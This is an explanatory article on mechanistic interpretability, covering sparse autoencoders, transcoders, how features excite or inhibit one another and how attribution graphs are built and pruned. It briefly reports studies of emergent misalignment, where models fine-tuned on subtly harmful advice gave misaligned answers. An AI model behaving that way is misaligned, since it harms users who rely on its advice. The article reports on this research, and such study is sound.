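# How Features Excite and Inhibit Each Other in Language Models, and How the Resulting Circuits Are Mapped

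## Features, layers and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. In language models, much of this research works with features, which are learned units that are active on few inputs and usually track a concept a person can name, such as a city, a coding error or a sarcastic tone. Researchers can use features to describe a model's internal activity, but the description explains little until they also know how the features affect one another. For example, if a model has one feature for sarcasm and another for politeness, researchers need a way to find out whether the first switches off the second, and what that would explain about the model's behavior.

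If a sarcasm feature suppresses a politeness feature, that might explain why polite phrasing disappears when the model answers in a mocking tone. Other causes are possible, and turning the sarcasm feature off should have a different effect in each case. If the sarcasm feature was suppressing the politeness feature, the politeness feature should become active. If nothing in the text activated the politeness feature, it should stay at zero. If both features were active but pulled the choice of the next word in opposite directions, the politeness feature's level should not change.

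As an illustration, Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one labelled "sarcasm" at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and one labelled "politeness" at layer 11. Since layer 7 comes before layer 11, the sarcasm feature could in principle affect the politeness feature. But the labels are not evidence that it does, and nobody appears to have published a circuit that joins a sarcasm feature to a politeness feature in any model.

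### How information moves through a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and punctuation marks) and produces new tokens one at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical representation of the token. The vector passes through a series of layers, and each layer reads from it and adds its output to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

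A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at a pronoun can pick up something from a noun several words back. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ as

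$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which for a fixed input is roughly a change of scale. Because every step is an addition, the stream after layer 11 equals the original token representation plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added up to that point. The question about sarcasm and politeness is tractable because the input to a feature at layer 11 is a sum, so a researcher can ask how much of it came from a particular earlier source.

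After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token that could come next, and converts the logits into probabilities.

### From neurons to learned features

The obvious units for such an analysis are the MLP's neurons, the individual numbers to which it applies its nonlinear function. Researchers long thought neurons unsuitable because many are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. If a neuron responded to sarcasm, French verbs and football scores, researchers could not attribute its effect on other neurons to sarcasm alone.

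The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. Since there are too few dimensions to give each concept its own axis, concepts are represented by directions that overlap slightly. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can fit three at 120 degrees to one another. When one of the three concepts is present at full strength, a measurement along either of the other directions gives minus one half instead of zero. Discarding negative values removes this error if only one concept is present at a time. With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and cite a 2024 result in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its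 own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to recover these directions from a finished model's activity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from their employer Anthropic. In slightly simplified notation, an SAE takes a residual-stream vector $x$ and computes

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

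Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, which measures how strongly the feature is present at one token. The encoder vector $e_i$ is the direction the feature reads, the decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction it writes, and $b_i$ and $c$ are constants. The quantity inside the brackets is the feature's preactivation. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature with a negative preactivation is inactive and contributes nothing to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training penalises both the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the total feature activation. The second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given token.

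The three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's middle-layer activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

Templeton and colleagues also checked whether their features were just individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. They then had a language model write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons and use those explanations to predict activations on unseen text. By this measure, the features were clearly more interpretable. The correlations are good evidence that SAE features differ from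 individual neurons. The evidence against using neurons as units of analysis is weaker, since later work has found MLP neurons easier to interpret than this comparison suggests.

An SAE describes the model's state at one place but not the computation that produced it, which is a drawback for tracing influence. Several MLPs lie between an SAE feature at layer 7 and one at layer 11, and each can transform the signal in ways that neither feature reveals. A transcoder addresses this by imitating the MLP. It has an encoder, threshold and decoder like an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder's features and follow the signal through them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features, a variant in which each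 feature can also write to all later layers.

None of these methods yields a unique list of features. According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs trained identically except for the random seed often share fewer than half their features, although broad groups of related features tend to be more consistent. A larger SAE can also split one feature into several. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Sarcasm also has several features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o, lists separate features for sarcastic advice, satire in reported speech and sarcasm in fiction, and Templeton and colleagues found one for sarcastic praise. Referring to "the" sarcasm feature is a simplification, because the feature for sarcastic praise might suppress politeness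 while the one for sarcasm in fiction has no effect on it.

### How features get their labels

Features have no labels when training ends. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages on which the feature is most active. They also compare its decoder vector with the directions that raise each token's logit to find the tokens that the feature promotes. A person, or more often a language model, then writes a short description. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) extends this automation to the labelling that researchers do when they map circuits, which otherwise takes a great deal of human work.

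The two kinds of evidence can disagree. For the sarcasm entry on Neuronpedia, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied the label "sarcasm", and OpenAI's GPT-5 described a sarcastic or ironic tone, "especially mock agreement". But the tokens the feature promotes most are ".listdir", a fragment of Python code, and "Branch", both with very small scores. This is probably because layer 7 is too early to affect the output directly, so the feature acts through later layers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for sarcastic asides at layer 31 of 62 in Google's Gemma 3 27B. That feature promotes "infallible", "perfect" and "foolproof", words a sarcastic speaker might use, which supports this explanation.

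A different doubt is whether the politeness feature responds to polite language or to mentions of politeness. It is active on only 0.019% of tokens, compared with 0.163% for the sarcasm feature, and the longer of its two labels describes it as a detector of words that signal a courteous tone, such as "politely". "She declined politely" contains such a word, but "Would you mind closing the door?" is polite without one. If the feature tracks mentions of politeness, a sarcasm feature that suppressed it would not explain how polite the model's output is.

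Researchers can test a feature's label in two main ways. The first is to check its specificity, meaning whether the concept is present when the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features. Strong activations fitted the labels well, but weak ones fitted less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The second is steering, which means setting a feature's activation to a chosen value and observing the output. When researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

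Sensitivity, meaning how reliably a feature is active when its concept is present, is much harder to measure. One known cause of misses is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. Barez and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" feature that stays inactive on "short" because a feature for that word is active instead. Absorption complicates the study of inhibition because an absorbed feature and a suppressed feature both have an activation of zero.

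Labels also depend on which texts the labeller examines. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" and seemed to detect typos. Templeton and colleagues then found that it was inactive on typos in English prose but active on division by zero, and concluded that it represented errors in code. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes a GPT-4o feature that appears to represent "explanatory content" when judged by web documents. In chat conversations, the feature is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and after further tests OpenAI renamed it the "assistant persona" feature. Lindsey and colleagues call their own labels "very rough interpretations", and it seems right to treat all feature labels that way.

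### From features to circuits

A circuit is a set of features together with the links through which they produce a behaviour. More broadly, the nodes of a circuit can also be neurons, attention heads or whole layers. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes a simple circuit of learned features. When the examples in a prompt call for antonyms, features that detect the task activate features that execute it, which cause the model to output the antonym.

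The idea comes from research on vision. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus showed that the early layers of an image classifier detect edges and that deeper layers respond to more complex patterns. Chris Olah and colleagues built on these findings in 2020 with a research programme called Circuits, which treated a vision network as a collection of interpretable features joined by algorithms that people could understand. The first well-known circuits in language models had attention heads as their nodes because researchers had no better units. By mid-2024, SAEs could extract features from large production models. Templeton and colleagues wrote that a satisfactory analysis of safety-relevant features would probably require studying the circuits they take part in. The following year, Lindsey and colleagues mapped circuits of learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and compared their tools to those neuroscientists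 use to draw a wiring diagram of the brain.

Barez and colleagues divide current circuit research into two lines, according to what a circuit is meant to explain. Some researchers look for the components that reproduce a capability across a dataset of prompts. Others trace how features combine to produce the model's output on a single prompt. The difference matters for claims about sarcasm and politeness because a link that operates in one sarcastic reply may be absent from the next.

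The nearest published findings are consistent with such a link but don't establish one. Vetter and colleagues trained four open-weight models on subtly harmful advice and compared their average feature activations with those of models trained on sound advice from the same fields. The models trained on harmful advice had more active sarcasm features and less active features for empathetic language. When the researchers raised a feature for "polite uncertainty markers" in a Gemma 2 model trained on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers dropped from 27.5% to 1.25%. Politeness of a kind therefore counteracts the bad behaviour, but the training could have raised the sarcasm features and lowered the empathy features separately, with no link between them.

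Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, because they traced influence inside the model while it processed a prompt. They added single polite or abusive words to factual questions and tested three small models. Features sensitive to the added word gained influence while those involved in the core reasoning lost it, and the shift grew with the toxicity of the word. This result concerns two broad groups of features. A claim about sarcasm and politeness would require measuring how far the sarcasm feature's activation lowers the politeness feature's preactivation on a given prompt.

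## What it means for one feature to excite or inhibit another

The direct effect of one feature on another is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the weight of the link between the two. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper that accompanies Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, write the effect of a source feature $s$ on a target feature $t$ as

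$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and the weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount by which the target's preactivation changes for each unit of source activation. If the product is positive, the link is an excitatory edge, and if it is negative, the link is an inhibitory edge. ("Edge" is the term in graph theory for a line between two nodes.)

The target's preactivation is the sum of all its incoming edges. These edges come from other features, the original token representations, and error nodes, which stand for the part of the model's activity that the features do not reconstruct.

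### Where the sign comes from

The formula follows from the fact that the residual stream is a sum. In the simplest case, both features are at the same token position and the source is in an earlier layer. An active source adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. The target then measures the stream along its own encoder vector. Leaving out constants and the normalisation step, the target's preactivation is

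$$h_t = e_t \cdot \Big(\sum_s a_s d_s + r\Big) = \sum_s a_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t) + e_t \cdot r,$$

where $r$ is everything in the stream that does not come from features. The weight is therefore the dot product $d_s \cdot e_t$. It is positive if the source writes in roughly the direction that the target reads, negative if the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, and zero if they are at right angles.

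For example, in a stream with only two dimensions, a source that writes $(-1.5, 2)$ has a weight of −1.5 to a target that reads along $(1, 0)$, so it inhibits that target. The same source has a weight of +2 to a target that reads along $(0, 1)$, so it excites that one. Whether a feature is excitatory or inhibitory therefore depends on the target.

In a real model, exact right angles are rare, so almost every pair of features has some weight between them. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, either positive or negative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls the disturbance from such overlaps cross-talk. A slightly negative weight may be only cross-talk, so the size of an inhibitory edge matters as well as its sign.

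A feature in a cross-layer transcoder has a separate decoder vector for each later layer, so its weight to a target is a sum of dot products, some of which may cancel each other out. If the source and target are at different tokens, attention carries the signal between them, so the weight also depends on where the model attends on that prompt. In principle, the same two features could have a positive weight on one prompt and a negative weight on another.

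The activations of most SAEs and transcoders are never negative, so an edge has the same sign as its weight when the source feature is active and is zero when the source is inactive. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, an SAE in which one feature can take positive or negative values. According to the paper, ordinary SAEs need two features for a scale such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". With signed activations, an activation of −2 and a weight of −1.5 would produce an edge of +3.

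### A worked example with sarcasm and politeness

In an invented example, a politeness feature with a threshold of 3 receives +5 from features for dialogue and +3 from a feature for a courteous request, giving it a preactivation of 8. Ameisen and colleagues use an activation function called JumpReLU, which leaves a preactivation unchanged if it is above the threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The politeness feature's activation is therefore also 8.

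Now suppose a sarcasm feature has a weight of −1.5 to the politeness feature. The outcome depends on how active the sarcasm feature is.

| Sarcasm activation | Edge to politeness | Politeness preactivation | Politeness activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| 3.2 | −4.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | −6 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | −9 | −1 | 0 |

The preactivation falls by 1.5 for each unit of sarcasm. The activation falls with it until sarcasm reaches about 3.3, and then drops from 3 to zero. Increasing sarcasm further doesn't change the politeness feature's activation. The same weight can therefore weaken a feature on one prompt and turn it off on another.

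The result also depends on the target's other inputs. If the dialogue features contributed +9 instead of +5, politeness would still be active at 6 with sarcasm at 4. If nothing excited the politeness feature, it would be inactive with or without the edge of −6. An inhibitory edge explains why a feature is inactive only if the feature would otherwise have exceeded its threshold.

### Disinhibition

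Two inhibitory links in a row can raise a feature's activation. Suppose the sarcasm feature is active at 4, and a third feature, for sincere apologies, connects to it with a weight of −1. If the apology feature becomes active at 2, sarcasm falls to 2, and politeness, which was inactive, becomes active at 5. The apology feature has no direct link to the politeness feature, but as long as the sarcasm feature stays active, each unit of apology adds $(-1) \times (-1.5) = 1.5$ to politeness's preactivation.

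Neuroscientists call this disinhibition. It can only occur when there is inhibition to remove, so if the sarcasm feature is already inactive, the apology feature has no effect on politeness. The politeness feature also needs excitation from elsewhere, because removing the sarcasm feature's −6 would not activate it if it had no positive inputs. *Basic syntax from speech* (2023) applies the term to a network that generates spoken words, and proposes that disinhibition is how the network can produce several words in one output.

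Lindsey and colleagues found what looks like disinhibition in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. On the English prompt, the active features for an opening quotation mark in English text had only weak and mixed direct effects on the features that promote "large", but they inhibited features that suppress the English word "large" and promote its equivalents in other languages. One of these quotation-mark features had its strongest negative edge to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and suppresses it in other languages, especially English.

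Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that English is the model's default output language. They changed the output language by swapping one language's detection features for another's. That experiment confirms that these features matter, but it doesn't isolate the path through two inhibitory links.

### Direct and indirect effects

An edge measures only the direct effect, which reaches the target without passing through another feature. The effect of the apology feature on politeness is indirect because it works by changing the sarcasm feature.

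A source feature can have direct and indirect effects of opposite sign on the same target. Suppose sarcasm also excites a feature for mock courtesy, such as "how very kind of you", with a weight of 0.5, and that feature excites politeness with a weight of 2. The indirect path adds $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ to politeness for each unit of sarcasm, while the direct edge subtracts 1.5. As long as all three features stay active, the total effect is −0.5 per unit. If the indirect path were twice as strong, the total would be +0.5, and sarcasm would raise politeness overall.

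Lindsey and colleagues found a related pattern when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the Python expression "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards the wrong answer, "9", but also activated later features that used 9 as an intermediate step in reaching 27.

Indirect effects are necessary because direct edges can only be added together, which limits what they can compute. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that should be active whenever two numbers add up to 5, as in 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each number makes a fixed contribution to the feature's preactivation, so the preactivations for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If both problems that add up to 5 exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must too. The model therefore needs intermediate features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, these include features that respond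 to particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9.

Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on which features the researchers use. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the whole path to features in layer 1. The simpler graph is easier to read, but it hid a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. Similarly, a single inhibitory edge in a cross-layer graph could represent several steps in the model.

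Ameisen and colleagues combine direct and indirect effects in an influence score, which adds up the strengths of all paths from one node to another. They discard the signs of the edges first, so a high score shows that the source matters to the target, but not whether the source excites or inhibits it.

### Four meanings of inhibition

Researchers use "inhibition" and similar words for at least four different effects. In the sarcasm example, one feature lowers another feature's preactivation.

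A feature can also lower the logit of a token. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it predicted "basketball" with 65% confidence. Features related to "sport" raised the logits of basketball, football and other sports. Features related to basketball raised the basketball logit and had negative edges to the football logit. An edge to a logit is computed like an edge between features, except that the direction the model uses to score the token replaces the encoder vector. A lower football logit does not mean that any football feature became less active.

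In work on attention, inhibition usually means lowering an attention score, which affects how much information one token position takes from another. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines "inhibition heads", attention heads that turn a later head's attention away from one of two names in a sentence. An attention score depends on both positions, so a feature at one position has this effect only in combination with a feature at the other. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for measuring such combinations. Lowering attention can also raise the preactivation of a feature at the receiving position, which happens when the token losing attention was inhibiting that feature.

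Finally, an output can lose to a competing output without being inhibited. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognise the name, and it apologised instead of answering. Features related to sports still promoted naming a sport, but a parallel pathway promoted the apology more strongly.

This can happen because each token's probability is calculated from all the logits. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one naming a sport and one beginning an apology, with logits of 4 and 2. The sport then has a probability of 88%. If the apology's logit rises to 6, the sport's probability falls to 12%, even though its own logit is still 4. A fall in a token's probability is therefore not evidence that a feature inhibited it.

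### Opposite meanings and features that rarely occur together

Features with opposite meanings do not necessarily inhibit each other. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found one group of features that prepare the model to give an antonym and another that prepare it to give a synonym. Yet every encoder vector in one group had a positive dot product with every encoder vector in the other, and even the most opposed pair of decoder vectors had a dot product only slightly below zero. These comparisons do not measure inhibition, however, because an edge between two features depends on the decoder vector of one and the encoder vector of the other.

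Opposite directions do not reliably have opposite meanings either. Wieciech and colleagues examined their signed features in two small language models and rarely found that a feature's positive and negative sides were opposites in a way a person could name.

Two features rarely occurring together is also weak evidence of inhibition. A feature for cake recipes and one for division by zero may never be active on the same token, because few texts mention both. According to Ameisen and colleagues, features that never occur together can still have large weights between them, and these weights may have no effect on the model's behaviour. But a strong negative weight may also be why two features never occur together. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know whether the target would become active without the source.

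### Sign conventions

Ablating a feature, which means setting its activation to zero, changes the target in the direction opposite to the edge's sign. In the worked example, reducing the sarcasm feature's activation from 4 to zero raises politeness's preactivation from 2 to 8, a change of +6 that corresponds to an edge of −6. Likewise, if ablating a source lowers the target, the source was excitatory. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses the opposite labels. In the 80.1% of edges it labels "inhibitory" in its main experiment, ablating the source lowered the target, so most researchers would call those edges excitatory.

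Zhao states the usual convention in terms of derivatives. An active feature excites an output if a small increase in the feature's activation would raise the output, and inhibits it if a small increase would lower it. Zhao warns that this test is reliable only for small changes, because larger ones can alter the model's attention patterns and normalisation. Ameisen and colleagues hold both fixed when they calculate edges, which makes the arithmetic exact for their simplified copy of the model, but the original model may respond differently.

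Researchers also use "inhibiting" for their own interventions, as when they reduce a feature's activation to test a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues often reduce it past zero to the negative of its original value, which the feature could never reach by itself. Doing this to the sarcasm feature in the example would change its activation from 4 to −4 and its edge to politeness from −6 to +6. Politeness's preactivation would rise to 14, compared with 8 if the sarcasm feature were set to zero.

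## Building a graph of feature interactions for one prompt

An attribution graph shows how active features directly affect each other and a model's output on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues imitate the model's MLPs with a transcoder, correct the imitation so that it matches the model exactly on that prompt, and calculate the graph's edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph and group similar features before interpreting it.

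### Training a cross-layer transcoder

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which has a separate set of features at every layer of the model. The features at layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^\ell$, and their activations are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell).$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell$ is the encoder vector of one feature. The transcoder then predicts the output $y^\ell$ of the layer's MLP, using the features at that layer and at all earlier layers:

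$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

In a model with ten MLPs, a feature at layer 3 therefore has eight decoder vectors, one for each MLP from layer 3 to layer 10. Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big).$$

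Here $\|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^\ell\|$ is the length of feature $i$'s concatenated decoder vectors, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so making a strongly active feature more active barely increases the penalty. The penalty is therefore roughly a count of the active features. It includes the decoder length because the transcoder could otherwise lower the penalty without changing its output, by halving an activation and doubling the decoder vectors.

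Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 235 active features per token and an error of 21.7%. Training a transcoder takes considerable but not prohibitive compute for outside researchers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 would take roughly 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and that training 5 million for the 9-billion-parameter version would take 3,844 hours.

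### Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs

Researchers can build a "replacement model" that runs on any text by replacing every MLP with the transcoder's predictions and keeping the original attention heads. But errors accumulate, because an error at one layer changes the input to the next. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues included only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement model that disagrees with the original on half of such prompts is a poor basis for explaining a particular output.

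To explain one output, they therefore build a "local replacement model" for that prompt alone. They run the original model, compare each MLP's output at each token with the transcoder's prediction, and add the difference back as a constant, called an error node. For example, if one entry of the output is 2.0 and the prediction is 1.7, that entry of the error node is 0.3. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from every other position, and the denominators used in normalisation. With these corrections, the local replacement model has exactly the same internal activity and output as the original on that prompt.

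### Why a preactivation is exactly the sum of its edges

Freezing these quantities makes the interactions between features linear, so each source's contribution does not depend on the others. Take normalisation as an example. Suppose one source writes $(3, 0)$ to a two-dimensional stream, another writes $(0, 4)$, and the target reads the first entry after the model has divided the vector by its length. The combined vector $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so the target reads 0.6. But the first source alone would produce a reading of 1 and the second 0, which do not add up to 0.6. If the denominator is frozen at 5, the contributions are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the correct reading.

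Attention works similarly. An attention head takes a weighted average of information from other positions and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. The weights normally depend on the text in a nonlinear way, but once they are frozen, the head only multiplies by constants and adds. The transcoder has replaced the MLPs, so the only nonlinear step left is the threshold inside each feature, which applies after the feature has added up its inputs. The signal therefore passes only through additions and multiplications by constants between one feature's activation and the next feature's preactivation, so a target's preactivation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

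To calculate an edge, Ameisen and colleagues have to include every route that the signal can take through the frozen model. Their formula is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J_\ell\; e_t .$$

$d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. $J_\ell$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that links the residual stream at the source's position and layer $\ell$ to the stream at the target's position and layer. It sums all the routes through attention heads and the residual stream. For example, say a source has an activation of 5, and an attention head carries its signal to the target's position with an attention weight of 0.4. If multiplying the decoder vector by the head's matrix gives a vector whose dot product with the target's encoder vector is 2, this route contributes $5 \times 0.4 \times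 2 = 4$ to the edge.

The calculation passes the target's encoder vector backwards through the frozen model, because following every source forwards to every target would be slow. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on the open-source library of the same name, that one backward pass gives the exact direct effects of all earlier nodes on the target. Researchers repeat the pass for each active feature and each output token they want to explain. Inactive features normally have no node, so the graph does not show some kinds of inhibition. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so researchers cannot trace a path back beyond them.

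### An exact match on one prompt is weak evidence about mechanism

The local replacement model matches the original model because researchers add error nodes that supply whatever the transcoder misses. A transcoder with no features at all would also give an exact match, since the error nodes would then contain the entire output of every MLP, but the resulting graph would explain nothing about how the MLPs compute that output.

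A low reconstruction error makes the graph more informative, but the model could still be using a different mechanism from the transcoder's. Suppose the model multiplies two numbers and the transcoder adds them. Both give 4 when both numbers are 2, but if one number is 3 instead, the model gives 6 and the transcoder gives 5. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder could have no error on its training data and still have learned a fundamentally different function. They call the degree to which the mechanisms agree "mechanistic faithfulness", and they test it by changing features and comparing the effects.

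In arithmetic, the mechanism shown in a graph may well differ from the model's own. In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced a joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. It cites evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of addition instead contain "lookup table" features for particular combinations of digits. The report attributes the difference to training, which rewards transcoders for preserving information but not its geometry. Each graph also covers only one calculation, such as 57 + 39, so researchers have to compare many graphs to find a general method of addition.

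### Measuring influence along many steps

Ameisen and colleagues calculate their influence scores, which include indirect effects, from an influence matrix. They first remove the signs of the edges and divide each edge by the total input to its target, so that the inputs to every node add up to 1. They put these shares in a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The influence matrix is

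$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ contains the paths of one step, $A^2$ the paths of two steps, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The series comes to an end because signals only move to later layers, so no path can be infinitely long.

A tiny invented graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" shows how this works.

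| Target | Incoming edges |
|---|---|
| Basketball feature | "Jordan" token +4, error node +1 |
| "Say a sport" feature | "sport" token +3 |
| "basketball" logit | basketball feature +6, "say a sport" feature +3, "Jordan" token +1 |
| "football" logit | "say a sport" feature +3, basketball feature −3 |

The "Jordan" token provides 10% of the input to the "basketball" logit directly. It also provides 80% of the input to the basketball feature, which in turn provides 60% of the input to the logit. The "Jordan" token's total influence on the logit is therefore $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.58$. The "sport" token has an influence of 0.3, and the error node has the remaining 0.12.

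How the inhibitory edge to "football" is counted depends on how researchers remove the signs. If they take absolute values, the basketball feature and the "say a sport" feature each account for half of the input to "football", but the result no longer shows that the basketball feature is inhibitory. If they set negative edges to zero instead, which Ameisen and colleagues mention as an alternative, the "say a sport" feature accounts for all of the input and the basketball feature appears to have no effect on "football".

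The choice matters more for longer paths. Setting negative weights to zero removes any path with two inhibitory links in a row, as in disinhibition, while taking absolute values keeps it. Neither method handles opposing paths well. In the earlier example, sarcasm lowered politeness directly by 1.5 per unit and raised it by 1 through mock courtesy, so the total effect was inhibitory. Absolute values treat the two routes as if they reinforced each other, and zeroing leaves only the excitatory route. The pruning pseudocode published by Ameisen and colleagues uses absolute values, which is the better choice for studying inhibition.

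Their pruning also tends to remove edges that inhibit outputs, because it weights each logit by the token's probability. If "basketball" has a probability of 65% and "football" 5%, an edge that provides half the input to "basketball" scores 0.325, but one that provides half the input to "football" scores only 0.025. The more a feature suppresses a token, the less likely the suppressing edge is to survive. A suppressed token may not even have a node, because circuit-tracer by default includes only the most likely tokens until they reach 95% of the total probability, up to a maximum of ten.

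### Pruning the graph and scoring what is left

To prune a graph, Ameisen and colleagues rank its nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for 80% of the total. They then recalculate the influence scores and keep the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of about 500. They chose both thresholds by hand to balance detail and readability.

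Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features that researchers can interpret. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that come from features or tokens instead of error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. In the invented graph above, with "basketball" as the only output, the replacement score is 0.88, because the error node has an influence of 0.12. The completeness score is higher, at 0.94, because the other inputs to the basketball feature still count in full.

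Pruned nodes count as errors. Ameisen and colleagues report the following results for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Moving from the loosest threshold to the default removes about three-quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. A graph with 55 nodes is small enough to study by hand, but nearly a third of the important inputs then come from error nodes or removed nodes.

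Scores also depend on the type of transcoder. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

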